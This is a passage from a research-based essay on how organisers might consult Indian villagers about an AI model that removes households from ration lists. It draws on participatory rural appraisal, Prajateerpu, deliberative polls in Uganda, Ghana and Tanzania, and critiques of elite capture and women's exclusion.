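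The voice in which people hear something also matters. Wadhwa and her co-authors showed 61 health workers in Rajasthan the same advice from four imaginary chatbots. One told stories about named colleagues, one reported what most colleagues did, one spoke for the health department and one was neutral. The workers chose the storyteller over the health department in 90 percent of direct comparisons. But when the researchers made half the advice wrong, the workers often followed the storyteller's bad advice too. They were better at telling good advice from bad when the department's stiff official voice gave it, particularly where the right course was unclear. The researchers acknowledge that trusting a colleague's experience is usually sensible. But villagers may trust a neighbour in the same way, so a neighbour's moving story could persuade them whether or not it was typical. The organisers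 can tell the widow's story, but should put the seeds beside it.

Since no presenter is neutral, two who disagree are safer than one. Someone from the food office could argue for the model, and someone from a charity such as ASEEM could argue against it. They would draw lots for who goes first, speak for the same length of time, and use the same seeds. Each should have to answer the other's best point, so the official must address the 8 families and the critic must say what should replace the model.

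*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which compared several ways of explaining a language model's answers, offers some indirect support for this. People who thought they could solve a problem given time did best, and accepted fewer wrong answers, when the explanation gave points for and against the answer. A summary of the model's reasoning helped them least. Villagers who know their neighbours but not the software may be in a similar position. But with two live speakers instead of a written list, the better talker may win. The facilitator can reduce this risk by having the presenters leave before people discuss what they heard.

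Presenters also tend to treat an objection as a misunderstanding. Sehgal and colleagues cite research in Bihar in which 146 health workers explained why women rejected advice. The workers often blamed family pressure or local custom, but when they described how they would respond, they mostly offered more facts about health. Similarly, a food officer who hears that the model is unfair might explain the name matching again, even though the villager may have understood it the first time.

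Participants should question the official as well as listen to him. They can prepare in small groups without him, and give their questions to a confident speaker if they are afraid to ask them. It helps to ask about events more than opinions: how many families got their grain back last year, how long it took, and who visited them. The facilitator repeats each answer aloud so that the official can correct it and the villagers can remember it. If the official doesn't know who can overrule the model, he should tell the villagers so.

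## Judging whether the input is informed

After the presenters leave, the organisers will have to decide how much weight to give the villagers' opinions about the model. PRA earned its reputation on subjects that villagers know better than visitors do, such as crops, rainfall and who is poor. A farmer who ranks ten kinds of tree for firewood has probably burned most of them. But nobody in the village has seen the ration model, which runs on a computer in a distant city, compares records that villagers cannot inspect, and may behave differently next year if the supplier updates it. Villagers also see only some of its results. They hear when a neighbour loses her grain, but not about the 6 households that the model missed or how the next village has fared.

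PRA usually relies on people to correct one another, but that safeguard is also weaker here. It depends on what Chambers called common knowledge, and the villagers share little knowledge of the model. A sceptic could reasonably predict that the exercise will collect rumours, mix them with the opinions of whoever explained the model, and present the result as the villagers' own views.

### What each kind of judgement requires

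The sceptic's doubt is stronger for some questions than for others, because people discussing the model will make three different kinds of judgement.

| Judgement | Example | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter | How many families may wrongly lose their grain for each undeserving family removed? | How often each mistake happens, what follows from it, and what the alternative is |
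| Who should answer for them | Who must restore the grain, and who pays for the meals that a family missed? | Who has the power and the money to act |
| Which technical remedy would work | Would matching dates of birth as well as names prevent mistakes? | How the matching works, and what happened when somebody tested the change |

Villagers know better than any engineer what a month without grain does to a family. Abel Kinyondo, a Tanzanian researcher who helped organise a poll on how his country should use its natural gas, made a similar point. He told the American broadcaster KPBS (2015) that the choice was about priorities, and "People, regardless of their education level, they know what they want." But people can know they want a clinic without knowing whether the gas will pay for one, and they can't weigh a harm they have never heard of. If the food office passed its merged records to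 the police or to moneylenders, nobody in the queue at the ration shop would notice. The organisers therefore have to tell people about the less visible effects, but they don't need to explain the software that produces them.

Deciding who should answer for a mistake takes even less technical knowledge. Passengers hurt in a bus crash can demand compensation from the owner without knowing which bolt failed. Similarly, the villagers can hold the food office responsible whether a clerk, the matching software or the supplier caused the error, and let the office recover the compensation from whoever was at fault.

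Villagers usually don't know enough to choose a technical remedy. For example, they cannot work out by discussion how many wrong matches checking dates of birth would prevent. But they may know that many older people are unsure when they were born, and that a clerk wrote down 1 January for all of them. They can often say why a remedy would fail in their village and what result it would have to achieve, and somebody else should then test it.

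Many proposals combine a view about harm with a prediction. People who say "stop using the model" think it does harm, and they also expect whatever replaces it to do less. A facilitator can separate the two by asking what people would want if the old village officer took over again.

Software updates affect some answers less than others. A rule that somebody must visit before the grain stops would make sense for almost any version, but accepting 8 wrong removals for the sake of 12 right ones makes sense only while those figures hold. The villagers' record should therefore include the figures they relied on.

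### Prajateerpu

In June 2001, 19 people in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh judged a government farming plan that included genetically modified (GM) crops. The exercise was called Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". Like the ration model, a GM seed comes from distant experts, and nobody can tell how it will behave by looking at it. *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2003), written by two of the organisers, describes how the exercise worked.

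Researchers from the University of Hyderabad asked community workers for names, then interviewed people in their villages. They wanted small farmers near or below the poverty line who were open-minded, had no close ties to charities or political parties, and were likely to be articulate. They chose 18 farmers, most of them Dalits (the lowest group in the caste system) or members of indigenous groups, and one woman from a town. Fourteen of the 19 were women. In Pimbert and Wakeford's *An introduction to Prajateerpu*, the organisers say they favoured the poor and did not try to represent everyone.

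The jurors watched three half-hour videos, each about a different future. The government's plan, Vision 2020, would merge small farms, bring in machinery and GM crops, and cut the share of people living off the land from 70 to 40 percent. The other two videos covered organic crops for export and local self-reliance. Thirteen witnesses then gave evidence, including a state agriculture official, a government adviser on biotechnology and a man from the seed company Syngenta. The jurors spent about as much time questioning the witnesses as listening to them. They could also combine parts of different plans.

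They rejected GM crops, including insect-resistant cotton and rice enriched with vitamin A. They also opposed contract farming, farm mergers and machines that replace labourers. They asked for self-reliance, diverse crops and community control over resources.

P. B. Sawant, a retired Supreme Court judge who chaired a panel overseeing the jury, said that the farmers had "cornered government policymakers", who could not answer their questions about social effects. This is good evidence that people with little schooling can question experts, but weaker evidence that they understood GM crops. The jurors knew the harms to land and jobs well. But one of them, Anjamma, later told an audience at the British parliament that GM crops would have little foreseeable effect on malnutrition, a prediction that depends on plant science and nutrition as well as on what villagers eat. Other farmers chose differently.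 India approved insect-resistant GM cotton in 2002, and within about ten years it covered roughly 90 percent of the country's cotton land, although people still dispute how much smallholders gained.

The verdict caused a long quarrel. The organisers' report criticised Britain's aid department, DFID, which was funding the Andhra Pradesh government. *The people's vision*, by Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford, says that DFID complained and that one of the two British institutes involved withdrew the report. The institutes also suspended one of the report's two main authors and disciplined the other. After protests in India and Britain, they reversed these decisions, and one director apologised. This is the organisers' account, and Kuruganti was one of the jury's facilitators.

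Critics said that the organisers had not tried hard enough to involve powerful institutions and had imposed a simple consensus by editing out dissent. Kuruganti and colleagues reply that DFID agreed to join the oversight panel and then withdrew, the World Bank declined, and the state government and Syngenta sent witnesses. They add that the critics had not attended the hearings or watched the full video record, and that DFID provided much of the critics' funding.

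The organisers are more convincing than their critics about invitations. Their reply on consensus is less convincing, because Pimbert and Wakeford had already written that, with little time left, the facilitators encouraged recommendations that most jurors could agree on. This left differences between farmers on dry and irrigated land unexplored, though it isn't the same as editing out dissent. The organisers had also begun with partners who were worried about Vision 2020. A jury of poor farmers would probably have rejected a plan to move millions of people like them off the land however fairly it was presented, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the presentation was fair.

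John Gaventa, a researcher in the same tradition, thought that critics who looked for neutrality were missing the point. *Participatory processes for policy change*, by Scoones and Thompson, summarises his view that an event like this should be judged by the dialogue and practical results it produces. That may be a good way to judge a campaign, but someone who hears one side argued well and the other badly can be confident and still misinformed.

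### Polls in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania

Deliberative polls offer better evidence because their organisers choose participants at random instead of looking for good talkers, and measure opinions before and after the discussions. Participants answer questions in private, discuss the subject in small groups for two days, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the same questions again. In three African countries, organisers used videos and spoken interviews so that people who could not read could take part. James Fishkin of Stanford University, who invented the method and holds its trademark, co-wrote all the studies below, so none of them is independent of him.

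| | Uganda, 2014 | Tamale, Ghana, 2015 | Tanzania, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Floods, landslides, land and family size | Water, sanitation and food | Natural gas |
| Participants | 201 and 217, in two districts | 208 | 370 |
| Knowledge of the subject | No test reported | Correct answers rose from 25.1 to 37.5 percent | Rose by a third of a standard deviation |
| Opinions that changed significantly | 11 of 36 in each district | 28 of 40 | 3 of 5 policy areas |

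About two-thirds of the Ugandan participants had no more than primary schooling. Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues (2017) report in *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* that support in Butaleja district for flood warnings by text message fell from 60 to 42 percent, while support for sirens rose from 79 to 92 percent. The researchers think people had considered how unreliable the electricity and phone signal were. If so, villagers used local knowledge to improve a decision about technology. Participants also wanted small clinics and schools near their villages, whereas officials had been merging these into larger ones. People explained that girls might be assaulted on a long walk to school, which would not show up in a budget.

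The Ghanaian results are harder to interpret. Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberation for Development*, asked five multiple-choice questions. The share of correct answers rose significantly on four of them, but people still got most answers wrong after two days. Some questions hardly mattered to the decisions, such as how much more crowded Tamale is than the surrounding region. Someone could get that question wrong and still have good reasons to oppose watering vegetables with waste from toilets.

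The changes of opinion in Tamale are also less impressive than they look. People rated the importance of 40 proposals, and the average rating rose for all but one, a mobile phone service for farmers. Two days of discussion may have persuaded people that nearly everything mattered more, or they may have wanted to please their hosts, as the men in Bangalore did when they praised the interviewer's video. Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and that the arguments for most proposals were stronger than the arguments against.

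Less educated people might adopt the opinions of the more educated. To check, the researchers counted how often a small group's average moved towards the position its better-educated members had started from. This happened 54 percent of the time in Tamale, and 24 and 42 percent in the two Ugandan districts. If less educated members had always deferred, the figures should have been much higher. This measure can detect some kinds of domination, but it can't show whether less educated people understood what they heard.

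The Tanzanian poll comes closest to testing that, and its subject, offshore natural gas, was as remote from most participants as a ration model. The decisions involved export prices, contracts and national savings. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2018) report in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* that many experts doubted a largely rural electorate with little education could grasp the issues. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* by randomly assigning 2,001 people to receive nothing, watch a half-hour video, or watch the video and be invited to a two-day discussion in Dar es Salaam.

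The video alone raised knowledge by 0.13 standard deviations, and the video with discussion raised it by 0.33, although the difference could be due to chance. Only discussion changed opinions. Those who took part in it became more willing to sell the gas abroad and less keen on handing out the income as cash. These shifts were mostly about as large among poorer people, and among those who knew little about politics and current events, as among everyone else. The exceptions included a smaller shift against cash among richer people. The researchers did not separately test people who could not read.

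Similar shifts could mean that poorly informed people were able to follow the discussion, or that everyone deferred to the same experts. Two findings are evidence against deference. Participants still preferred to spend the gas money quickly, against orthodox economic advice, and their final opinions did not depend on the initial opinions of their discussion leader or the others in their group. The discussion leaders' training probably mattered. In an earlier exercise in São Tomé and Príncipe, leaders who were free to argue for their own opinions strongly influenced the result.

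The Tanzanian results suggest that counting seeds will not be enough for the ration model, and that people need time to argue about what the seeds mean. They don't show that the method would work as well for AI, because Tanzanian experts could at least tell participants the basic facts about the gas, while a food office may not know its own error rate. Meta's forums asked people in India and Nigeria about AI, but only online, so many families on a ration list could not have joined.

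### Literate people who don't understand AI either

Defenders of the villagers could reply that educated people also know little about AI and are still allowed a say. In a late 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only 30 percent of American adults recognised AI in all six everyday uses they were asked about. The officials who refused Bismillah Bee her grain could read, but they still accepted the software's wrong match.

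Lund and Teel (2026) go further in *AI Literacy*, writing that even most designers of generative AI don't fully know how it works. They argue that a person with modest technical skills who questions a system's assumptions has a kind of understanding that a skilled but unquestioning user lacks. They offer no data for this. The ration model is easier to explain than a chatbot, since an engineer could say exactly why it confused two names, so the food office has less excuse for not understanding its model than a chatbot's makers would.

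The reply does expose a double standard. The office can hardly dismiss the villagers for not knowing how often the model is wrong if the officer who signs the removals doesn't know either. But the officer's ignorance doesn't make the villagers' answers informed. It would be sensible to check what everyone knows, starting with the officer.

### Checking what people have understood

A check of understanding should test the explanation more than the people who heard it, and nobody should lose the right to speak by failing it. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Freire would also object to a quiz that rewards reciting. The facilitator can avoid both problems by asking people to apply what they have heard, and by using the results only to decide what to explain again and how to report the scores.

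Doctors sometimes ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, to find out whether the doctor explained them clearly. Facilitators could similarly ask participants to explain the model to a neighbour who has just arrived, and listen for points chosen beforehand: the model compares government records, it can confuse two people, and a named official can restore the grain. A person who says "the machine looks at us and decides" has missed at least the first of these. Several people should try, including quiet ones, because one good talker can hide what the rest have not understood.

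Predicting a result. The facilitator describes four invented households in another village and asks whether the model would flag each one:

- A widow has no land, but her late husband had almost the same name as a man who owns a tractor.
- A rich trader has registered his truck in his cousin's name.
- A family has had a bad quarrel with the ration shop owner.
- A family lost everything in a fire last week, but the records still list the motorbike that burned.

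These cases test whether people realise that the model uses only what is in the records. The organisers should run the households through the software beforehand, because they might predict its answers wrongly themselves. Each participant should answer out of the others' hearing, as people did in the African polls. Someone who guesses has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right, so if all 30 participants guessed, about two would do so.

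Asking participants for reasons helps the facilitator judge whether their scores are informed. When a woman places one seed on "appeal by telephone", the facilitator asks why. "My son takes the phone to work" connects the score to her life, while "It is bad" does not, though she may just be shy. A fluent reason can also be based on a mistake. If a man opposes the model because he thinks no official can overrule it, the facilitator should tell him who can, then ask whether he wants to move his seeds. If he does, his first score was uninformed. If he leaves them because the official never answers the door, he may know more than the facilitator about how the system works in practice.

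A facilitator can check whether people have understood a question by asking it again in different words. Early on, she asks whether the office should visit a family before stopping its grain. An hour later, she asks whether the office may stop the grain first and visit afterwards. People who agree with both may be trying to please her, may not have followed, or may have changed their minds, so she should ask which. Chirawurah and colleagues found a related sign of understanding in Tamale. Before the discussions, people's views on growing fewer vegetables with clean water explained about 9 percent of the variation in support for a ban on untreated waste water. Afterwards they explained about 23 percent, so people's answers to the two connected questions had become more consistent with each other. Consistency is only partial evidence of understanding, though, because people can also be consistent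 about a false belief, such as that computers never err.

### When a group does not understand

Suppose a group of 10 women discusses the model, and 6 of them still think a clerk picks the names. The facilitator should first explain it again in a different way, preferably with a different person speaking. If the first explanation was a talk, the group could act out the name matching. A woman who has understood may explain it better than the facilitator can. The facilitator then repeats the check with new households, because everyone will have heard the answers for the old ones.

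If that fails, the group can discuss a narrower question. Women who do not understand how the software matches names can still say how many days a family can manage without grain, or which official they would trust to hear an appeal. They should leave aside whether the office ought to match dates of birth.

If the question can't be narrowed, for example because the office wants to know whether to renew the contract, the organisers should report the result of the check beside the scores, such as that 4 of 10 women knew what the model does and 6 were judging a clerk. They should not quietly leave out the 6, whose fear of losing their grain may be well founded whether a clerk or the model picks the names. If the whole group was uninformed because the office would not disclose the model's error rate, the organisers should report that too, since no explanation could have made up for the missing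 figure.

Labelling answers as uninformed also makes it easy for the organisers and the food office to discard answers they dislike. Kuruganti and colleagues believe this happened after Prajateerpu, when powerful critics attacked the method and drew attention away from the verdict. To make this harder, the organisers should settle the checks and the standard for passing them before scoring begins. Someone who has not seen the scores should mark the answers, treating "keep the model" as strictly as "stop it".

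## Running the discussion so that the powerful do not speak for all

People may understand the ration model and still not say what they think of it. A widow who rents her plot from the village head is unlikely to contradict him in front of the neighbours. An official who hears only from him may then report that the village agrees.

### A session in order

A group of six to ten people could hold its discussion in about two hours, roughly as follows:

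1. The group meets on its own, at a time and place that suit its members. No official, shop owner or village leader attends unless the group has invited them.
2. Two people run the session. The facilitator asks the questions, and the note-taker writes down what people say in their own words and notices who has not spoken. Both explain who is paying them and who will read the notes.
3. The group agrees on a few rules. Anyone may speak, stay silent or leave, and anyone may object to a question.
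4. The facilitator opens with a question about events, such as "What happens here when a family's grain stops?" People can answer from experience without declaring themselves for or against the model.
5. The facilitator lays out the route of a ration decision again with the brick, phone and cup. Each person puts a stone where somebody ought to catch a mistake, so even a shy person can take part.
6. The facilitator keeps quiet. She might count slowly to twenty before rephrasing a question, since a facilitator who fills every pause will soon be doing most of the talking. If one man goes on at length, she can ask the others to move their stones before he continues.
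7. The note-taker reads the notes aloud, disagreements included. People correct them and decide what the organisers may repeat outside the group.
8. Each group says whether it wants to meet the others. If any group refuses, the organisers hold no joint meeting and report the groups' views side by side.

Reading the notes aloud is slow, but it can catch errors that a well-meaning team would otherwise miss. Mosse (1993), in *Authority, Gender and Knowledge*, gives an example from western India. Villagers told a PRA team that "house collapse" was one of their problems, because wood had become scarce and mud walls fell down without it. The team summarised this as a problem with houses made of local materials, as if the villagers wanted cement ones.

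### One village that took part and one that refused

Mosse was a consultant to the project he described. It worked with Bhil tribal communities where Gujarat, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh meet, in some of the poorest districts in India. Britain's aid agency funded it, and a large Indian fertiliser cooperative ran it. The aim was for poor farmers to plan their own improvements to crops, soil, water and woodland.

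In July 1992 the project's community organisers moved into the area and spent two months getting to know people. For the first PRAs they picked small villages with no known factions and with leaders who seemed supportive. Teams of 8 to 10 people then stayed for up to four days to draw maps, walk the land and rank crops and trees with the villagers.

This went well in a village in Rajasthan. People got over their initial worries and discussed soil erosion, lost forest, debt and schooling. Farmers marked on a map where they could conserve soil and water, and estimated how much labour the work would take. But even here, one of the village's two main descent groups took the lead at first, and the other was less involved.

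In a village in Madhya Pradesh, people refused to cooperate, and the team left after a day. The villagers feared mainly for their land. In their experience, outsiders who talked about development wanted to build a dam, plant trees on government land that villagers were farming, or make way for industry. A team that walked across the fields and drew maps looked much like land surveyors.

The project's participatory manner made things worse. When staff in some villages said they had no fixed objectives because the villagers would set them, people suspected the staff of hiding their real aims. Staff also sat on the ground to put people at ease, but the Bhil found this odd because they were used to officials who kept their distance. One woman in the Madhya Pradesh village said the visitors were on the ground today, but "tomorrow you will be sitting on our heads".

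The team had also misjudged who led the village. The organisers had befriended the sarpanch, the elected head of the local council, who had good connections outside the village, but the patel, a traditional tribal leader, had more influence within it. The patel appears to have seen the project as a threat, and he blocked it.

Organisers of a session on the ration model could easily repeat both mistakes by getting permission from an elected head whom few people follow and then announcing that they have no agenda. Mosse found that villagers mainly wanted to know "who are you, and what is your interest in us?" Organisers could reply plainly that the food office is paying for the meeting, will decide by a certain date whether to visit families before removing them, and has not offered to stop using the model.

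### How a public meeting arrives at agreement

Mosse thought the two villages had more in common than their results suggested. A PRA feels informal to the visitors but formal to the villagers, because important strangers, sometimes foreigners, sit in the school or temple and write down what people say, and money may follow. Villagers therefore tend to present the community's official view of itself. They say "we want" and keep their differences private. They may also describe a sensitive matter such as bonded labour as if it happened only in the past, which makes a time line hard to interpret.

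The visitors also have reasons to accept this version. Mosse admits that the project's staff needed an agreed plan for each village and had no method yet for handling conflicting views, so they sometimes accepted a consensus they had helped to create.

Powerful people can use such a meeting for their own ends without bullying anyone. Mosse borrows the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "officialising strategies" for the ways influential people get others to accept a private interest as the general one. In one PRA, a sarpanch who wanted the contract to put up a school building presented this as the community's need for education. He gained little from this because schools were not one of the project's priorities. Mosse suspected that other leaders did better, since many had learned to frame their requests around themes that funders liked, such as the environment, gender and poverty.

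In a discussion of AI, the equivalent of the school contract might be a local review committee. Suppose the village head proposes that a committee of respected residents check every flag before the office stops anyone's grain. This sounds like human oversight, which AI laws and funders favour, and it might well have saved the widow's ration. But the head would probably chair the committee, which would let him decide which flagged families keep their grain. The facilitator can raise this problem without accusing him, by asking each group separately who should sit on the committee and what a family should do if it has quarrelled with a member.

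### Why the women were absent

Very few women came to the project's first PRAs. Those who did come drifted in and out, and they played no part in the planning sessions at the end. Mosse, who drew on the observations of his colleague Mona Mehta, gives several reasons:

- The season was wrong. The project had chosen a time of year when few families were away looking for work, but this was also when women were busy weeding.
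- The sessions took women away from their work. They lasted for hours at a central place, far from the house and the field.
- The setting was public. Bhil women did not usually take part in gatherings in places such as schools, especially with outsiders there.
- People treated maps, tables and charts as men's business. Some women who tried the exercises got bored, gave up and began to sing.

The project had also started without its full number of trained women fieldworkers, so hardly anyone could meet women elsewhere.

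Women who did speak in public mostly mentioned health, children, food and housework, which were acceptable subjects for them, and said little about farming. An outsider could easily conclude that they had no opinions on it. Some of their requests, including a hospital, a flour mill and a village shop, were easy to leave out of the summaries because they did not fit the project's categories. Other concerns do not suit a diagram. Mosse cites a researcher who asked a group of women in Sierra Leone to draw the improvements they would like. The women replied that "the changes we need cannot be drawn", and talked about overwork and violent husbands.

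A consultation on the ration model would miss a great deal if it left women out. Under India's food security law, the eldest woman in a household is normally listed as its head on the ration card. She may also have to find something else to cook when the shop turns the family away. A woman facilitator could discuss this with her at home while she works, without using a chart. Mosse suggests stories, songs and practical demonstrations as other ways for women to explain what they know.

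He acknowledges the limits of his argument. He was describing the first few months of one project, in an area where nobody knew the organisation, and he says that power and gender do not hinder PRA everywhere. He also could not tell how often private interests lay behind a stated need. The project was already changing its methods by the time he published. His paper is good evidence that these things happen, even in villages without great differences in wealth, but it does not measure how common they are.

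### The "tyranny" debate

In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), an essay collection that includes a chapter by Mosse, editors Cooke and Kothari ask more broadly whether participation itself can be a way of exercising unjust power. They suggest that facilitators may override local decision-making that already works, that group discussion may strengthen people who are already powerful, and that participatory methods may have crowded out better ones. In his own chapter, Cooke draws on social psychology to argue that groups can go wrong even without a bully. For example, everyone may go along with a plan that nobody wants because each person thinks the others want it.

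*Living up to Ambitions* (Lavigne Delville, Mathieu and Sellamna, 2001) reports that PRA teams in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, held their own sessions instead of working through the baitos, elected councils that talked with farmers every day. The teams therefore lost the support of the bodies that could have acted on the results. The paper also criticises what it calls the illusion of community, the belief that people who live in one place want the same things.

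Irene Guijt, who wrote the wealth-ranking instructions, and Meera Kaul Shah had already attacked this belief in *The Myth of Community* (1998), a collection they edited on gender in participatory development. They argued that the idea of a harmonious community had allowed practitioners to overlook how far women's interests differ from men's. This criticism came from within the field, as Shah had helped to spread PRA around the world.

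Kapoor, in *The devil's in the theory*, blames Chambers's view of power. Chambers divides people into "uppers" and "lowers", such as officials and villagers, men and women, or teachers and pupils. He expects change to come mainly when uppers choose to listen, step back and give up some of their power, and he thinks they will enjoy doing so. Kapoor asks why uppers would agree to this, and what lowers should do in the meantime. In the ration village, an officer who has learned to listen might agree to visit families before stopping their grain, but the villagers would have no way to make his successor do the same if he refused.

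Kapoor also notes that Chambers has many rules for how facilitators should behave but hardly any for how participants should treat one another. Chambers feared that even minimal rules would make PRA rigid. But without rules, the facilitator alone has to keep the debate fair, which gives her considerable power. Kapoor contrasts this with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standard for fair debate, in which nobody is excluded or coerced and anyone may raise any relevant subject, including the rules. Habermas does not expect real meetings to meet this standard, and a tenant will still fear her landlord after he has agreed to it. Even so, a few spoken rules take almost no effort, and they let a participant object to an interruption without relying on the facilitator's goodwill.

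Two sets of replies followed. Cornwall and Pratt complain that academic critics, including Mosse and Kapoor, rarely draw on practitioners' experience. They say these critics either confuse PRA with participatory development in general or treat one version of it as the whole, when it is a loose family of practices. They also say the *Tyranny* book mostly irritated practitioners, who had long been debating the same problems, often with more sophistication. The complaint about experience is fair to Kapoor, whose article is mainly about Chambers's writings. It applies less well to Mosse's 1993 paper, since he was on the team that the village turned away, and he warned against generalising from that case. The variety of PRA also doesn't help much if the version a funder pays for is the public meeting.

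In *Participation* (2004), Hickey and Mohan reject the conclusion that participation is merely rhetoric, but accept that it has had trouble with power and politics. In a 2005 article, they argue that participation should rest on a radical idea of citizenship, so that people take part as holders of rights who can make claims on the state. In *Tyranny/Transformation*, Christens and Speer review the 2004 book alongside an earlier one and treat it as extending the debate that the earlier book began.

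Events in Telangana support Hickey and Mohan. The state rechecked cancelled ration cards because the Supreme Court ordered it to, and thousands of families had their applications approved. A well-run village meeting probably could not have achieved this on its own. One practitioner quoted in *Pathways to Participation* said that PRA raises expectations but "leaves people without the tools to fight for what they want". In the ration village, the facilitator could at least tell each group what the law entitles families to and where they can appeal.

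### Who gains from the ration model

The facilitator needs to know what powerful people want in order to stop them from speaking for everyone, and their interests in the ration village are not obvious. The district officer can report savings each time the model removes a household. The ration shop owner loses a little income, because he earns a margin on the grain he sells. A village head who used to get names added to the list may resent the software for taking away his influence, or he may gain new influence by interceding for families that it flags.

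Ordinary households are divided as well. The 6 that the model should have flagged but didn't have good reason to keep quiet or praise it. A family entitled to grain that has never had a problem may be glad to see cheats removed, particularly if it expects this to leave more grain for everyone else. The 12 correctly flagged households and the 8 wrongly flagged ones may all demand that the office stop using the model. A facilitator who assumes that only the weak criticise the model and only the powerful praise it will therefore often be wrong.

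The deployer's presence also affects which subjects come up. Mosse's team collected plenty of information about crops and soil, but the PRAs produced nothing on villagers' use of government land or their relations with the forest department. Both subjects were known to be important in the area, but villagers did not think they were the project's business. If a food officer sat in on the ration discussion, people would probably mention misspelt names but not bribes, or would say that only the previous officer took bribes.

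Sending him out after he has answered questions will help, but everyone will still know which office paid for the meeting. Kapoor points out that people may perform for a funder and hide their disappointment when the funder fails to deliver what it promised. The facilitator can say early that the group may discuss anything to do with the grain, whether or not it involves a computer. If somebody mentions a bribe, the group should decide whether the remark stays in the notes, because an angry officer could make trouble for a family even without using a model.

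### What the remedies cost

Mosse recommends holding smaller meetings in neighbourhoods, having women staff work more with women, and not setting priorities in public until the staff know the village well. He adds that unless someone records who takes part, nobody may notice who is missing. These remedies all have drawbacks, as does private scoring.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it could cost |
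|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood groups | People in outlying settlements can speak without the village head listening. | Staff need more time, and one family may dominate a single street. |
| Women facilitators | Women can talk at home or in the field, while they work. | Organisers must find and train them, and poorer women may not speak freely to someone from a higher caste. |
| Private scoring | A tenant can score her landlord's proposal without his seeing. | People cannot question one another's reasons or correct mistakes. |
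| A delayed joint meeting | Each group can prepare its case before it faces the others. | The office may go on removing households in the meantime. |
| Attendance records | Organisers can see who is missing, silent or leaving early. | A list of names could help the office to identify its critics. |

Small groups mainly shift work from villagers to organisers. If all 30 participants attend one four-hour meeting with a facilitator and a note-taker, the villagers spend a total of 120 hours and the staff 8. If they meet in five groups of six for two hours each, with two staff per group, the villagers spend 60 hours and the staff 20. A consultant on a fixed fee will prefer the single meeting, so the funder should require small groups in the contract.

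Even if organisers hire women facilitators, they may undervalue what those women find. Mosse's colleagues spoke of an "aesthetic bias" towards attractive maps and charts, which earned fieldworkers more credit than untidy notes from conversations. Women fieldworkers who worked with women had more of these notes. The organisers could ask every team to report in the same plain form, with a few statements from each group and the reasons behind them.

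Chambers supports private scoring. Kapoor quotes his suggestion that people in a dispute put down proposals and use markers to agree or disagree anonymously. This may bring out opinions that nobody would voice, but Kapoor wonders whether making a conflict less personal settles it or only hides it. A sensible order would be to discuss the options, score them behind a cloth, then hear the totals and comment freely. In a group of six, one dissenting score may still be easy to trace. If several groups have similar results, the facilitator should pool their scores before announcing them. Otherwise, she should ask each group whether she may announce its totals at all.

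In some places a joint meeting may do harm however long the organisers wait. Lavigne Delville and colleagues report that in Albania, after decades of authoritarian rule, young villagers mocked the facilitators and tried to derail the public meetings. State representatives took over whenever they felt criticised, and former party officials dominated the debate as they always had. The ration village may be nothing like this, but if people there have only ever attended meetings to hear instructions, the organisers should keep to separate groups and home visits.

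Separate groups let people express their differences, but somebody must still settle them. Mosse saw this problem in his own project too, and considered PRA weak at solving it. The flagged families may want a visit before every removal, while others want the office to act faster. The organisers should pass on both demands with the reasons for each, and leave the food office to defend its choice. If they instead write a vague sentence that both groups can accept, the office can avoid defending its choice.

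As with the invitations, the note-taker can count people without naming them, and should record how many in each group spoke, stayed silent or left before the end. Mosse quotes his colleagues' remark that "the presence of women causes remark while their absence goes unnoticed". If eight women arrive and only three remain when the group reaches its conclusions, the notes should show that five left.

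### One person who scores for everybody

Some researchers have instead asked one trusted person to speak for a community. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had a designated lead, who scored AI-generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they showed the community as it wished to be seen. The researchers aimed for 300 scores from each lead and then trained a model to imitate the leads' scoring.

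The leads first consulted widely. One Kenyan organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners with impaired vision in 250 schools and colleges, held a workshop for 16 visually impaired people. It then visited schools in towns and villages, where more than 50 members helped to produce and review photographs. After three months, its lead could explain what the community wanted, such as pictures that showed blind pupils using their equipment properly and learning alongside sighted pupils. Few people in a two-hour meeting would be so well prepared. The organisations' contracts also paid for this time.

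Even a well-prepared lead is not entirely consistent. When one lead rescored some of the images after six months, the two sets of scores agreed only moderately (0.54 on a version of kappa, the measure used in the Honduran workshops), though most differences were a single point. The leads also found it hard to choose the worse of two images that failed in different ways, such as one that made a disabled adult look like a child and one that left out the disability. The researchers therefore asked for one overall score per image.

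On new images, the trained models' quality rankings matched the leads' rankings better than any standard measure the researchers tried, but the rank correlations were only 0.22 to 0.50. More importantly, the researchers checked each model against further scores from the same lead. This leaves the risk of elite capture untested, because the results cannot show whether other members of the community would have agreed with the lead.

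A single lead is easier to defend for images than for rations. Members of a disability organisation may disagree about details, but most of them gain from a respectful picture. In the ration village, a rule that protects the widow may also delay the removal of a family that her neighbour thinks is cheating. A lead who gave one score for both would have to decide whose interest mattered more, and the food office would never see that they had disagreed. A village could still use a lead to take each group's position to the office in the group's own words, provided that any group can correct or replace her.

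### An AI voice that asks the questions

Private interviews would avoid both the dominant speaker and the single representative, but they take a lot of staff time. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, tried using AI to conduct them. The study, conducted in late 2025, involved 315 married women without degrees in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, and 38 percent of them had never been to school. The ten questions began with age and education and went on to whether the women could go out alone, how they managed their periods, and who decided whether they would have another child.

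Twenty-one local volunteers each used one method with 15 women. Maurya then compared how many of the ten questions the women answered.

| Method | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| A volunteer reads a paper form aloud | 46% |
| A form on the woman's phone, with optional audio | 51% |
| A synthetic voice on a web page | 68% |
| An automated phone call in a neutral voice | 74% |
| A phone call from an AI that speaks slowly, reassures and offers to skip questions | 83% |
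| The same, with local forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

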